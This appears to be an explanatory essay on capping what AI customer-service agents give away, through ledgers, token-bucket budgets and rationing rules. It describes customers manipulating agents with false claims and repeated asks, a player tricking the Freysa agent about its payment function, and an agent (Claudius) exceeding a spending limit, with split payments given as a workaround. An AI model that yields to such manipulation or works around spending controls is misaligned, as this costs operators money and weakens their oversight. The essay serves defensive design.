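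Even so, the rates help to show where the retailer's money goes. If 200 customers a month tried manipulation, the least vulnerable of the five models would grant 13 credits and the most vulnerable 53, at a cost of $195 or $795. Both figures are far less than the $28,500 that went to opportunists, who didn't need to manipulate the agent. But if an airline's agent could waive a $300 fare difference, the same 200 people would cost the airline $33,600 at a success rate of 56%.

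### Asking again

All these rates describe a single attempt. Over *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, use the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for an agent that receives the same refused request again in new sessions. It gives the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds when each has probability *p* of succeeding. At *p* = 0.05, this chance passes 50% at the fourteenth try. For small *p*, it reaches 50% after roughly 0.7/*p* tries, so even an agent with a 1% error rate is more likely than not to have granted the request after 69 tries.

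The operator's reports can easily hide this. If 100 customers each ask up to 14 times and stop when they succeed, on average they will hold about 1,025 conversations and collect 51 credits. A report on conversations will show that the agent granted 5% of requests, which sounds strict, although 51% of the customers got a credit. The exposure formula works with either customers or conversations, as long as *n* and *p* use the same unit.

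Using an average for *p* overstates the chance of success over repeated tries when some requests are easy to get past an agent and others are nearly hopeless. If half of false claims succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 5%, for which the formula predicts a 51% chance of success after 14 tries. The true figure is 39%, because the first half reaches 77% and the second stays at zero. The overall figure cannot exceed 50% however many times people ask, since half the claims never succeed.

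In an extreme case, the agent always grants one claim in twenty and always refuses the rest. The average is again 5%, but repetition gains nothing, because every claim that can succeed does so on the first try. More generally, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is concave in *p*, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its value at the average *p*. Tian and colleagues therefore measured repeated requests directly, including requests to agents that had just correctly granted a similar one. An operator can do the same by sending each test request many times in fresh sessions and recording how many of the requests succeed at least once.

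Real customers may still do better than this calculation suggests. They choose what to ask for, and a forum tip will steer them towards the claims that work. They also learn from refusals, so the fifth attempt may be better than the first. Both effects raise *p* above the average the operator measured before release.

A second attempt may also reach a different decision-maker. 肖 describes how Li Ran, who runs an online clothes shop, told a buyer why the photographs of a supposedly destroyed garment looked wrong. The buyer dropped the claim at once, then filed it again the next day and asked the shopping platform to step in. Li refused again, but the platform paid the refund.

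### What it costs to ask

In a crypto game in November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency under instructions never to hand it over, and anyone could pay to send it a message. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and that the fee rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a cap of $4,500. Most of the fees went into the prize. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player misled the agent about the purpose of its payment function, and it released $47,316.

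Players succeeded once in 482 attempts, a rate of about 0.2%, which would be excellent for a support agent. Freysa lost everything because a single grant was worth the whole pot, so this was one large loss rather than cumulative concession. The game is more useful as an example of how charging for each message limits the number of requests. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the final message cost $449.22. At that price, an attempt was a good bet only for a player with at least a 0.95% chance of winning. Players sent fewer than three messages each on average.

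Complaining to the retailer is free but takes time. With a 5% chance of success, a false claim for $15 is worth 75 cents on average. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, that covers less than four minutes of typing. Most people wouldn't bother, and almost nobody would do it 14 times. If a customer's own AI assistant can write and send the complaint, the effort nearly disappears and both *n* and *N* can rise.

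Customers have started to use such assistants. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found them about three times more likely to use an outside AI tool than a company's own chatbot when they had a service problem. Use of the outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them. These tasks could include booking an appointment or submitting documents, so the survey shows that people are willing to delegate but gives little evidence about refund claims in particular.

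When assistants make it easier to ask for credits, more customers with valid complaints will ask too. Many people with a good reason to complain never do, so a budget based on past complaints doesn't account for them. If 1,500 of the retailer's customers have a valid complaint each month and only 500 currently write in, assistants that wrote in for all of them would raise the cost of crediting valid complaints from $7,500 to $22,500. That is well over the retailer's $12,000 budget, even without any credits paid to opportunists.

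## Deciding what the agent may give away in total

The fictional retailer's rule allows a $15 credit for each credible complaint, however many people complain. A stricter test of credibility would lower the total but not cap it. To cap it, the retailer needs a second rule that limits total credits, and somebody has to choose that limit.

### Weighing wrong refusals against wrong grants

If the agent refuses an honest customer, the shop may lose that person's future business. Suppose this business is worth $40 in profit and a $15 credit would have saved it. The wrong refusal then costs the retailer $25, while a wrong grant to an opportunist costs $15. If *q* is the share of honest customers among everyone who tells the same story, crediting them all is worthwhile when

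25*q* > 15(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above three-eighths.

In an ordinary month, 500 of the 800 people who ask are honest, so *q* is 62.5%. Crediting everyone leaves the retailer $8,000 better off than refusing everyone. After the forum tip, only 500 of 2,400 are honest, and the same policy leaves the retailer $16,000 worse off. With 500 honest customers, the policy breaks even at 833 opportunists, or 1,333 credits totaling about $20,000.

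That figure is a reasonable first choice for the limit, but it rests on the assumption that any extra requests come from opportunists. If a courier failure brings in 1,500 honest complaints alongside the usual 300 opportunists, the credits cost $27,000 and are still worth paying. But a retailer with only $20,000 to spare that month has to stop there, however valid the complaints are.

The retailer could therefore set two thresholds. Ordinary variation would rarely produce more than 900 credits, so once the agent has given that many, an employee reads a sample of the complaints to find out who is asking. Once the credits total $20,000, the agent stops offering them unless the employee has raised the limit.

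The $40 is the least certain number in this calculation. If an honest customer's future business is worth only $20, a wrong refusal costs $5 and the retailer loses $2,000 even in the ordinary month. The retailer can improve its estimate by comparing the later purchases of customers the agent credited with those of similar customers it refused.

The limit should cover only what the retailer is free to withhold. A refund that the law requires is not a concession, and the retailer still owes it after reaching the monthly limit.

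### Judging a reply as a policy

The calculation above judges a reply by what happens if the agent gives it to everyone who sends the same message. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, recommends this approach. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending a message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

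Anthropic gives the example of a user asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Claude should probably answer, because most people asking are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find elsewhere. Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such a gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse them. Claude can help with other tasks even if most users have bad intentions, because the potential harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. Anthropic adds that thinking of responses as policies can also help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

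The passage is mainly about harmful information, but the same reasoning applies to credits. Of 1,000 people who report a late birthday present in an ordinary month, about 625 are honest, and the agent should credit all 1,000. After the tip, only about 208 of every 1,000 are honest, so the agent should no longer credit everyone.

Users who send the same words may still differ in ways that the agent can check. The exercise can take into account the delivery record as well as the message. Someone whose parcel arrived on time, according to the record, belongs to a different imagined thousand from someone whose parcel was late. Without such a check, the agent has to give the same answer to people who deserve different ones. To soften this for innocent users, Anthropic says that Claude can decline without judgement and acknowledge that the person probably means no harm.

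Imagining 1,000 users helps an agent think about what share of them are honest, but not how many there are. Suppose one month in ten is a tip month and the agent can't tell which. Over ten months it receives 9,600 requests, of which 5,000 (52%) are honest. That is above three-eighths, so its best single policy is to grant every request. The retailer gains $56,000 over the ten months, but in the tip month it still pays out $36,000 and loses $16,000. A retailer that couldn't pay that month's bill would fail even though its agent had reasoned correctly.

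A running count would reveal the problem within days, because credits would rise from about 27 a day to 80. Anthropic says its guidelines can draw on patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and that Claude can rely on operators to have independent safeguards. A retailer that uses such a model should therefore keep the count itself and tell the agent when the policy has changed.

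### The chain-store paradox

Case-by-case reasoning can also fail when the agent knows exactly how many requests to expect. Suppose an angry customer with a weak claim will take up $25 of staff time unless the agent pays $15. Paying is cheaper in each such case, but other customers learn from it that anger works.

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a game with the same structure. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town a local shopkeeper may open a competing shop. The shopkeepers decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor opens, the chain store can yield and share the market, or fight with ruinously low prices.

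| What happens in a town | Chain store's payoff | Shopkeeper's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The shopkeeper opens and the chain store yields | 2 | 2 |
| The shopkeeper opens and the chain store fights | 0 | 0 |

In the 20th town there are no later shopkeepers to deter, so the chain store does better to yield and take 2 than to fight and take 0. The last shopkeeper works this out and opens. Fighting in the 19th town therefore can't deter the 20th shopkeeper, and the chain store yields there too. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that the same argument applies to every earlier town, back to the first. The chain store therefore yields in all 20 towns and collects 40.

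The chain store would earn far more with a reputation for fighting. If all 20 shopkeepers stayed out, it would collect 100. Even if it had to fight in the first five towns before anyone believed it, the other 15 would bring in 75. Selten accepted the logic of the backward argument but thought that a sensible player would try deterrence anyway. He concluded that explaining how people behave requires a theory of limited rationality.

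In a paper submitted in 1980, Rosenthal proposed that players should assign a probability to each later choice and reason backwards from those probabilities. A shopkeeper who had watched the chain store fight in five towns could then reasonably expect it to fight in a sixth.

In separate 1982 papers, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how a reputation can arise among fully rational players. They added a small doubt about what kind of chain store the shopkeepers face. In Kreps and Wilson's version, there is a small chance *p* that the store is a tough one that always fights. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight early, because yielding even once would prove it isn't tough.

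With Selten's payoffs, even a small chance that the store is tough can keep shopkeepers out. A shopkeeper who opens gets 2 if the store doesn't fight and 0 if it does, and one who stays out gets 1, so opening is worse than staying out if the chance of a fight is above 1/2. In the last town only a tough store fights, so the shopkeeper stays out if *p*, the probability that the store is tough, is above 1/2. In the town before, an ordinary store fights just often enough that, after a fight, the last shopkeeper thinks the store is tough with probability 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight in that town is then 2*p*, so the shopkeeper stays out if *p* is above 1/4. With *n* towns left, the threshold is 1/2ⁿ.

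If the shopkeepers start with a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the store is tough, the first 11 stay out, because 1/1000 is above 1/2ⁿ whenever ten or more towns remain. An ordinary store can expect 55 from those towns and 18 from the other nine, or 73 in total, compared with 40 when the shopkeepers are certain it is ordinary.

The retailer is in a similar position if customers tell each other about their payouts. Each weak claim is cheaper to pay than to fight, but each payment may encourage more claims. Every competitor in Selten's game is unwelcome, whereas many of the retailer's customers have valid complaints, and a reputation for refusing everyone would drive them away. The retailer therefore wants a reputation for refusing only invalid claims. Refusals deter such claims only if other customers hear about them, and people may be less inclined to post about a refusal than about a free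 $15.

The retailer has an advantage over Selten's chain store because it can bind itself. The store cannot credibly promise to fight in the last town, since everyone knows that yielding will be more profitable when the time comes. If the retailer's agent has no means of granting a credit outside the rules, angry customers cannot make it yield, and they will eventually learn this. The retailer should publish the grounds for a credit but not how much money is left, because customers who know the balance might rush to claim before it runs out.

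### Rationing claims that nobody can check

Delivery records can't settle a claim that a mug arrived cracked, but a result in economics suggests how to limit such claims without checking any of them. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) studies decisions that depend on facts only the participants know. Its solution is to link many similar decisions and let each person make a claim only as often as it is expected to be true.

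In one of their examples, two people vote between two options, and each cares either mildly or strongly about the outcome. The aim is to choose the option with more total support, weighted by how strongly each person cares. This fails in a single vote because everyone would claim to care strongly. Across many votes, the mechanism requires each person to report each level of feeling as often as it is expected to occur. Someone who uses a strong claim on a minor issue won't have it for a major one, so each person does best by being as truthful as the required frequencies allow.

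Jackson and Sonnenschein prove this for a broad class of decisions. The target rule must be efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. With *K* linked decisions, there is an equilibrium in which people lie only when their ration forces them to. The share of forced lies is on the order of 1/√*K*, so it shrinks as *K* grows. In every equilibrium, people's welfare is close to what the target rule would give them if everyone told the truth. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later found that one bound in the paper was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser bound, and the share of lies still vanishes.

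Robert Townsend studied the version closest to a shop's problem in 1982. He showed that an insurer can come close to the best outcome by limiting how often a person with an uncertain income may claim a bad year. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism reduces to Townsend's in that special case. Their mechanism also works over time if people are patient enough. Once people have made a claim as often as they're allowed, they can't make it again.

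Suppose one in five purchases has a real fault that the retailer can't verify. This rate is high, but it keeps the numbers small. A customer who makes ten purchases has two valid claims on average, so the agent grants the first two claims and refuses any more. An opportunist can now take $30 instead of $150. If faults occur independently, honest customers fare as follows.

| Real faults in ten purchases | Share of customers | Result of allowing two claims |
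|---|---|---|
| None or one | 38% | The customer has at least one claim to spare |
| Two | 30% | The allowance fits exactly |
| Three or more | 32% | The agent refuses at least one valid complaint |

About a third of honest customers are wronged, and 24% of all real faults go without a credit. These are the customers the shop has already let down most often. With 100 purchases and 20 allowed claims, the share of faults without a credit would fall to about 8%, but few people buy from one shop that often.

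Fault rates also differ between customers, which causes a more lasting injustice. Someone at the end of a rough delivery route might have a fault in two purchases out of five. With the same allowance, 83% of such customers would have at least one valid complaint refused. More purchases would not help them, because the allowance is too small for their fault rate. The theorem assumes that the organiser knows how often each person's claims should be true and that the decisions are independent, and a courier failure breaks both assumptions.

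Cash credits also weaken the incentive to be honest. If the remedy is a replacement, a customer who makes a false claim for an intact mug may have no claim left when an expensive lamp arrives broken. A $15 credit is worth about the same whichever purchase it is for, so the customer has little reason to save claims for real faults, and an impatient one might claim on the first two orders. Rationing credits therefore limits the retailer's cost per account more reliably than it encourages honesty. A person with forty accounts could still collect $1,200 by claiming two credits on each.

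An allowance works best as a threshold at which the agent asks for more evidence or passes the case to a person. A customer with a third broken item can then still get a remedy, but proving the fault will take more effort.

### Fairness when the money is short

A limit is unfair to customers who complain late if the retailer pays people in the order they ask. If the retailer stops paying at $12,000 in the month of the tip, and honest customers and opportunists arrive at steady rates, 167 of the 500 honest customers get $15 and the other 333 get nothing.

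Giving all 2,400 people $5 would treat them equally, but the honest customers would still receive $2,500 between them, and the other $9,500 would go to opportunists. To direct more of the money to people with a real complaint, the retailer needs better evidence, such as a check of each delivery before paying. If money is still short after the check, the retailer should reduce the credit for everyone with a confirmed fault before it refuses anyone, which seems fairer to me than paying whoever claims first.

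Customers who learn what others received will bring it up, as office staff did with Claudius's discounts. The Star's *You can now get discounts by haggling with AI chatbots* (2024) describes shoppers who tried to trick a haggling bot called Nibble and, when that failed, went online to compare who had got the best discount. The agent usually can't verify what happened in someone else's case, so it should apply the published grounds to the facts of the customer's own order.

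The agent also treats customers unequally if simply asking again can change its answer. Suppose it wrongly refuses one valid complaint in ten and its errors are independent. One in ten honest customers who accept the first answer will go without, compared with only one in a hundred of those willing to ask twice. Persistent opportunists gain as well. The agent should therefore grant a second request because of new facts or an error in its first decision, not because the customer reworded it.

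Some customers never ask for compensation. The retailer can pay everyone affected by a fault that its own records show, such as a late delivery, without waiting for complaints. If 1,500 customers had a confirmed late parcel, the $12,000 would give each of them $8. This removes the reward for being pushy, but it doesn't help with faults the records don't show, such as cracked mugs.

Customers the agent wrongly refuses also need a way to reach a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, businesses in the state must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. Access to a person makes a wrong refusal less harmful, although persistent customers will probably use it most.

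### Promises the retailer may have to keep

A limit on payments comes too late if the agent has already promised the money. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. A British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the tribunal called the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot "a remarkable submission".

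In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result when it dismissed a user's claim over a promise made by a general AI app. The user had asked about a university, and the app gave a false campus address and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to the lawyer Ivy Liang, the court did not treat the promise as an expression of the provider's intent, and the judgment is now final. Sixth Tone adds that the developer had not authorised the system to make commitments on its behalf. Lack of authorisation would be a weak defence for the retailer, which deployed its agent to settle complaints and gave it a tool for issuing credits.

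Firms sometimes honour a chatbot's offer without a court ruling. In 2026 a Toronto BMW dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer C$27,162.79 for their used car, according to The Drive. The customer asked for more, and a salesperson then withdrew the offer, calling it a chatbot error, and proposed C$20,000. The dealers' association UCDA thinks no enforceable contract existed, because the customer had made a counteroffer instead of accepting. But the story reached the press, and the dealership eventually honoured the original offer, according to The Autopian.

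Large, unusual concessions are easier to dispute than small, routine ones. dev.ua describes a British shop owner's account of a customer who talked a chatbot into a 25% discount, then 80%, on an £8,000 order. The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article discussing the case, argues that courts should apply the existing doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a business if its own conduct gives a customer good reason to believe that its agent can make the deal. A customer who haggled a bot into an 80% discount may struggle to show this, while one whom a support agent offers $15 for a late parcel has every reason to believe the agent can make that offer.

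Small, ordinary promises are therefore the hardest to disown, and they also add up. Suppose the retailer's payment system stops issuing $15 credits after the first 800, but the agent keeps offering them to the other 1,600 people who ask. The accounts show $12,000 spent, which is exactly the budget, but the retailer has promised another $24,000. Contesting any one of those promises would cost far more than $15, and breaking them all would anger 1,600 customers.

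The agent should therefore confirm that money is available, and set it aside, before it mentions a credit. If none is available, it must not pretend that the complaint was weak. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. The retailer's agent can likewise say that it can't offer a credit and explain how to reach a person who can.

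## Enforcing the total with budgets and rate limits

Suppose the fictional retailer wants to spend no more than $12,000 a month on concessions. The table lists five ways to enforce that limit, from weakest to strongest. The last column shows how much the agent could still give away in a month of 20,000 conversations.

| Design | What it limits | Most the agent could give away |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Nothing for certain | No fixed maximum |
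| A cap of $15 per transaction | The size of one credit | $300,000 at one credit per conversation |
| A quota of one credit per customer | What one account can collect | $15 for every account that asks |
| A budget for all customers | The total of the credits it counts | $12,000, plus whatever the count misses |
| A ledger that must approve each grant | The total of all concessions | $12,000 |

An agent told to stay within $12,000 can't tell when the money has run out if it sees only one session at a time. The retailer can add the running total to the prompt, but the agent still has to follow the instruction. In the month of the forum tip, 1,600 people ask for a credit after the money has run out. An agent that follows the instruction 95% of the time would still give credits to 80 of them, costing $1,200.

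A cap in the payment tool reliably limits each payment, but not the total. After Claudius acquired a PlayStation 5 despite its $80 limit, a Slashdot reader joked that it could have bought seven gift cards at $79 each and combined them. Nobody has reported this happening, but splitting a payment is an obvious way around any cap on single transactions.

A quota stops one account from collecting repeatedly, but it doesn't stop 1,900 opportunists who each ask once, so the retailer also needs a limit on the total. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends limiting each user's requests to an AI model and setting an overall cap to counter attacks that many users or accounts carry out together.

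### A ledger that approves each grant

A *ledger* is a record of concessions that ordinary software keeps outside the model and that the model cannot rewrite. It can do more than record. In the strongest design, the agent has no way to grant anything without the ledger's approval:

1. The agent sends the ledger the order number, the kind of concession, its value in dollars and the ground for it.
2. The ledger checks the cap, the customer's quota and the shared budget. If there is room in all three, it sets the money aside and returns a code.
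3. The agent offers the credit only after it has received the code.
4. The payment tool issues the credit only in exchange for a valid code. If the customer leaves without accepting, the code expires and the money returns to the budget.

The ledger can't be used to verify whether a mug arrived cracked, but it limits how much the agent's mistakes can cost, however persuasive the customer is. OWASP applies the same principle to emergencies, saying that the means of stopping an agent should be in the surrounding infrastructure and not depend on the agent's cooperation.

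The agent could still promise a credit in words without checking the ledger. A simple filter can hold back replies that mention a credit when no code exists, although it will miss some wordings. The retailer also has to decide what happens when the ledger is down. If the agent can grant credits without approval during that time, the limit no longer applies. Passing credit requests to an employee is slower but safer.

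### How a token bucket limits spending

The simplest shared budget is a monthly total that resets on the first day of the month. It allows the agent to give away $12,000 on 31 March and another $12,000 on 1 April.

Network engineers have a better method for traffic that arrives in bursts. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, asks the reader to imagine a bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate *r* until it reaches its capacity *b*. Sending a packet of data uses up tokens, and any tokens that overflow the bucket are lost. For the retailer, each token is a dollar it may grant. Over any period of length *t*,

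total granted ≤ *b* + *rt*.

The bucket holds at most *b* at the start, and at most *rt* flows in during the period. Every dollar the agent grants has to come out of the bucket, which can't go below zero, so the total can't exceed *b* + *rt*. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard, requires the limit to hold over all time periods, so requesters can't exploit a month-end reset.

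With a refill of $400 a day and a capacity of $1,200, the agent can grant at most $13,200 in 30 days. On 31 March and 1 April together, it can grant at most $2,000. If the retailer can't afford more than $12,000 in any 30 days, it can lower the refill to $360 a day.

The bucket's capacity determines how much ordinary variation the retailer can absorb. With 800 independent complaints a month and a full bucket at the start, chance alone would empty the bucket in about one month in a hundred. After the forum tip, customers ask for $1,200 a day and the bucket is empty within a day and a half. That gives the retailer a much earlier warning than a monthly total, which would have lasted until about the tenth. The agent can then keep granting about 27 credits a day, so customers who complain late in the month still have some chance of getting one.

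The textbook gives three options for a packet that arrives when the bucket is empty: delay it, drop it, or mark it as over the limit and send it with lower priority. A retailer could likewise delay the credit, refuse it, or pass the case to an employee. Delay is the kindest option for customers with a confirmed fault, and it works well for a short spike but fails if demand stays high. By the end of the tip month, the retailer would have 1,520 credits waiting and would owe $22,800, the kind of debt the budget was meant to prevent.

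A retailer can also run two buckets at once, as the textbook describes, with a small one to limit bursts and a large one to limit the average. A second bucket that holds $100 and refills at $50 an hour would limit a scripted attack to $250 in its first three hours, compared with $1,250 under the main bucket alone.

### Why linked accounts multiply a quota

Giving each customer a separate bucket is a weak limit on someone with many accounts. By the same arithmetic, *k* accounts, each with capacity *b* and refill rate *r*, can together take *k*(*b* + *rt*) in time *t*. If each account has a capacity of $15 and refills at $15 a month, one person with 50 accounts can take $1,500 in the first month and $750 in each month after that.

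Making accounts harder to open reduces *k*. OWASP suggests identity checks and other obstacles, but these also annoy honest shoppers. The retailer could also make new accounts worth less. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organisations may start with lower limits on using the company's models, and these limits rise automatically as the organisations build up a history. If the retailer's new accounts started with an empty bucket, the 50 accounts could take only $750 in the first month, and the person would have to wait for the buckets to fill.

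### Saving money for stronger claims

A shared budget limits how much the agent pays out in total, but it doesn't determine who gets the money. If the agent pays claims in the order they arrive, 800 weak claims in the first ten days can use up money that would have done more good later.

To compare claims, the retailer needs to estimate how much it gains per dollar of credit on each one. Suppose the gain ranges from $1 to $10 of future profit, so a $15 credit preserves between $15 and $150. The agent has to decide on each claim immediately, without knowing which claims will come later. Computer scientists call this the online knapsack problem, after a hiker who is offered items one at a time and has limited room in a knapsack.

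Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose (2008), in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, solved it for advertisers who buy search ads from a fixed budget. Their rule sets a minimum value that rises as the money runs out. If *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest possible values per dollar, and *z* is the share of the budget already spent, the minimum is

Ψ(*z*) = (*Ue*/*L*)ᶻ × (*L*/*e*).

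Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The rule gives these results for values between 1 and 10 and a budget of $12,000.

| Already spent | Minimum value per dollar | Minimum value of a claim for $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $3,634 | 1.00 | $15 |
| $6,000 | 1.92 | $29 |
| $9,000 | 4.38 | $66 |
| $10,800 | 7.19 | $108 |
| $12,000 | 10.00 | $150 |

The paper measures the rule by its *competitive ratio*, the largest factor by which someone who knew every claim in advance could outperform it. The ratio is ln(*U*/*L*) + 1, or 3.30 in this example, so the retailer always gets at least 30% of the best possible value.

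The proof compares the retailer's total gain with the most that someone with perfect foresight could have gained. Suppose the retailer has spent a share *Z* of its budget *B* by the end of the month. The minimum never falls, so every claim the retailer refused was worth less than Ψ(*Z*) per dollar. Someone with perfect foresight could therefore have gained at most about *B*Ψ(*Z*), apart from claims that both would have paid, which only bring the totals closer together. For each dollar it spent, the retailer gained at least the minimum in force at the time, and those minimums add up to *B*Ψ(*Z*) divided by ln(*U*/*L*) + 1.

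No rule can guarantee a better ratio, even one that makes some decisions at random. The hardest months begin with enough weak claims to use up the whole budget, followed by equally large batches of slightly stronger claims. The claims may stop after any batch, so the retailer has to spend something on each one in case it is the last.

If 800 claims worth $1 per dollar paid arrive first and 800 worth $10 per dollar arrive later, paying in order of arrival yields $12,000 of value out of a possible $120,000. The rising minimum yields about $87,000. But if only the 800 weaker claims arrive, paying in order yields the maximum possible $12,000, while the rising minimum yields only about $3,600 and leaves more than $8,000 unspent.

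Underspending also appeared in a simulation by Zhou and colleagues. An advertiser with $1,000 stopped winning ads early, finished with $425 unspent and made about 40% of the profit possible with perfect foresight. The researchers then let the advertiser bid more whenever the remaining money was enough for all the clicks still expected, which almost doubled the profit. With three days and $3,000 left, the retailer could do the same. It would normally expect about 80 more requests, costing $1,200 in total, so it can pay every claim that is worth more than the credit.

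Past data can help even more. In *An Algorithm for Stochastic Multiple-Choice Knapsack Problem and Keywords Bidding*, Zhou and Naroditskiy built a threshold from historical data and reached about 99% of the best possible result on a set of real bids. Past data may be a good guide to an ordinary month, but it is a poor one when a forum tip changes who is asking.

### When the threshold fails

The guarantee depends on each claim being small compared with the budget, as $15 is compared with $12,000. For a travel company with a $2,000 budget and $300 fare waivers, the correction in the paper raises the ratio from 3.30 to about 3.89. The operator must also know *L* and *U* in advance, because no rule can guarantee anything if a claim might be worth any amount. The calculation treats leftover money as worthless, so a retailer that can keep what it doesn't spend should be stricter about weak claims.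 The proof covers a fixed budget, not a bucket that refills.

A more serious problem is that a support agent can't see what a claim is worth, whereas an advertiser knows the price of a click. An opportunist tells the same story as an honest customer. If the agent scores claims by how convincing they sound, anyone who copies a good script from a forum will pass even the highest minimum score. Scores should rest on records such as a delivery date. Purchase history is also hard to fake, but it favours big spenders, so a new customer with a broken lamp could lose out to a regular whose parcel was a day late.

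The rule also treats equal claims differently depending on when they arrive. A claim worth $60 succeeds when the retailer has spent $6,000 and fails when it has spent $9,000. Lechowicz, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Time Fairness in Online Knapsack Problems*, prove that even an operator that knows the number of claims in advance can't make each claim's chance of success depend only on its value, unless it refuses everything.

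A flat minimum is fair for as long as the money lasts, but its competitive ratio can't be better than *U*/*L*, which is 10 here. A compromise sacrifices surprisingly little. Lechowicz and colleagues work out the best ratio a non-random rule can guarantee if it applies one standard over a share α of the budget. With values from 1 to 10, the ratio is 3.30 when α is 30%, 3.49 when it is 50%, and 4.79 when it is 80%. The retailer could therefore pay any claim worth at least the credit until it has spent half the budget. The minimum would then jump to 1.75 per dollar and rise from there. If customers compare how their claims were handled, the simpler rule seems well worth the slightly weaker guarantee.

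### Many sessions, one balance

Suppose forty customers are chatting with the agent when $30 remains in the budget. If every session checks the balance before any credit is deducted, each correctly finds enough for a $15 credit and grants one. The agent gives away $600 from a $30 balance.

Programmers call this a race condition. The signs are a balance below zero and several grants that list the same starting balance. To prevent it, the ledger must check the balance and subtract the money before the agent replies, in a single step that no other session can interrupt. Two sessions then receive a code and 38 receive a refusal.

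If the final amount is uncertain, the ledger can reserve the maximum and later release whatever isn't used. Anthropic does something similar to limit input to its models. It estimates the amount of input at the start of each request and adjusts the estimate as the request runs.

Reservations create two smaller problems. If 40 customers leave before accepting, their reservations tie up $600, or half of a full bucket, so reservations should expire after perhaps 15 minutes. And if the connection fails just after the ledger has set money aside, the agent may repeat the request and reserve a second $15. Giving each complaint its own reference number solves this, because the ledger can match the repeated request to the first and return the original code.

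### Concessions under another name

An agent that has used up its budget for customer credits may instead waive a delivery fee, accept a late return or send a free replacement. It need not intend to evade the budget, because an agent trying to help will use whatever tools still work. In Project Vend, refunds rose as discounts fell.

The retailer should suspect this if other concessions rise when credits become scarce. The remedy is to price each concession and have every tool that gives away something of value check the same ledger. A late return, for example, could be priced at the average loss on reselling the item. Information has no obvious dollar price, so it needs a different measure, such as a privacy budget.

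Anthropic uses both shared and separate rate limits. Two versions of its Claude Fable model share one limit on their combined traffic, so a customer can't get more capacity by switching between them. Claude Opus 5.5 has a separate limit from the older Opus 4 models, so a customer who reaches one limit can switch to the other. Separate limits make sense for computing capacity if different models use different resources, but they make less sense for a retailer, whose credits and refunds come out of the same account.

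### Emptying the budget on purpose

A budget protects the retailer's money, but it gives an attacker a new way to harm other customers. Somebody with 80 accounts can claim $15 on each, empty a $1,200 bucket within minutes and leave no credits for honest customers. A competitor might do this without wanting the credits.

Security specialists call a related attack *denial of wallet*. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) describes attackers who send an AI service huge numbers of requests to run up its owner's computing bill. A spending limit caps the bill, but once the attackers reach it, the service may stop for everyone.

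A bucket that empties unusually fast, mostly into new accounts, is a sign of this attack. One defence is to reserve part of the money for customers the attackers can't easily imitate. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation that may use 40,000 tokens (fragments of text) a minute and limits one of its workspaces to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The retailer could make all accounts less than 90 days old share a quarter of the budget. The 80 new accounts could then take at most $300 at once, leaving $900 for established customers. Honest newcomers, though, would have to compete with the attackers for the same quarter.

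The retailer should also plan what the agent will do when the bucket is empty. OWASP recommends that a system under heavy load keep some functions running instead of failing completely. The agent can still track parcels and process refunds that the law requires, and it can pass confirmed faults to an employee who has a small separate budget.

### Refusals that bring people back

An agent that tells customers "No credits are available right now" invites them to try again later. If they all return the next day, the agent has to handle each complaint twice, and the refilled budget goes to the most persistent customers. Several requests about one order are a clear sign of this, as is a rush of requests just after the budget resets.

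When a customer sends requests to Anthropic's service too quickly, the error usually states how many seconds to wait. If an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, the error omits the waiting time and gives the date access resumes, because retrying before then will fail. The caps range from $500 to $200,000 a month, depending on the customer's tier.

A shop shouldn't copy the part about the date, since customers who know when the money returns will all arrive then. A continuous refill removes most of the reason to rush. The ledger can also store one decision for each complaint, so that rewording a request doesn't change the answer. If the shop has confirmed the fault and just doesn't have the money to pay the claim yet, it can put the claim in a queue so that the customer doesn't need to ask again.

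### What the security guidance covers

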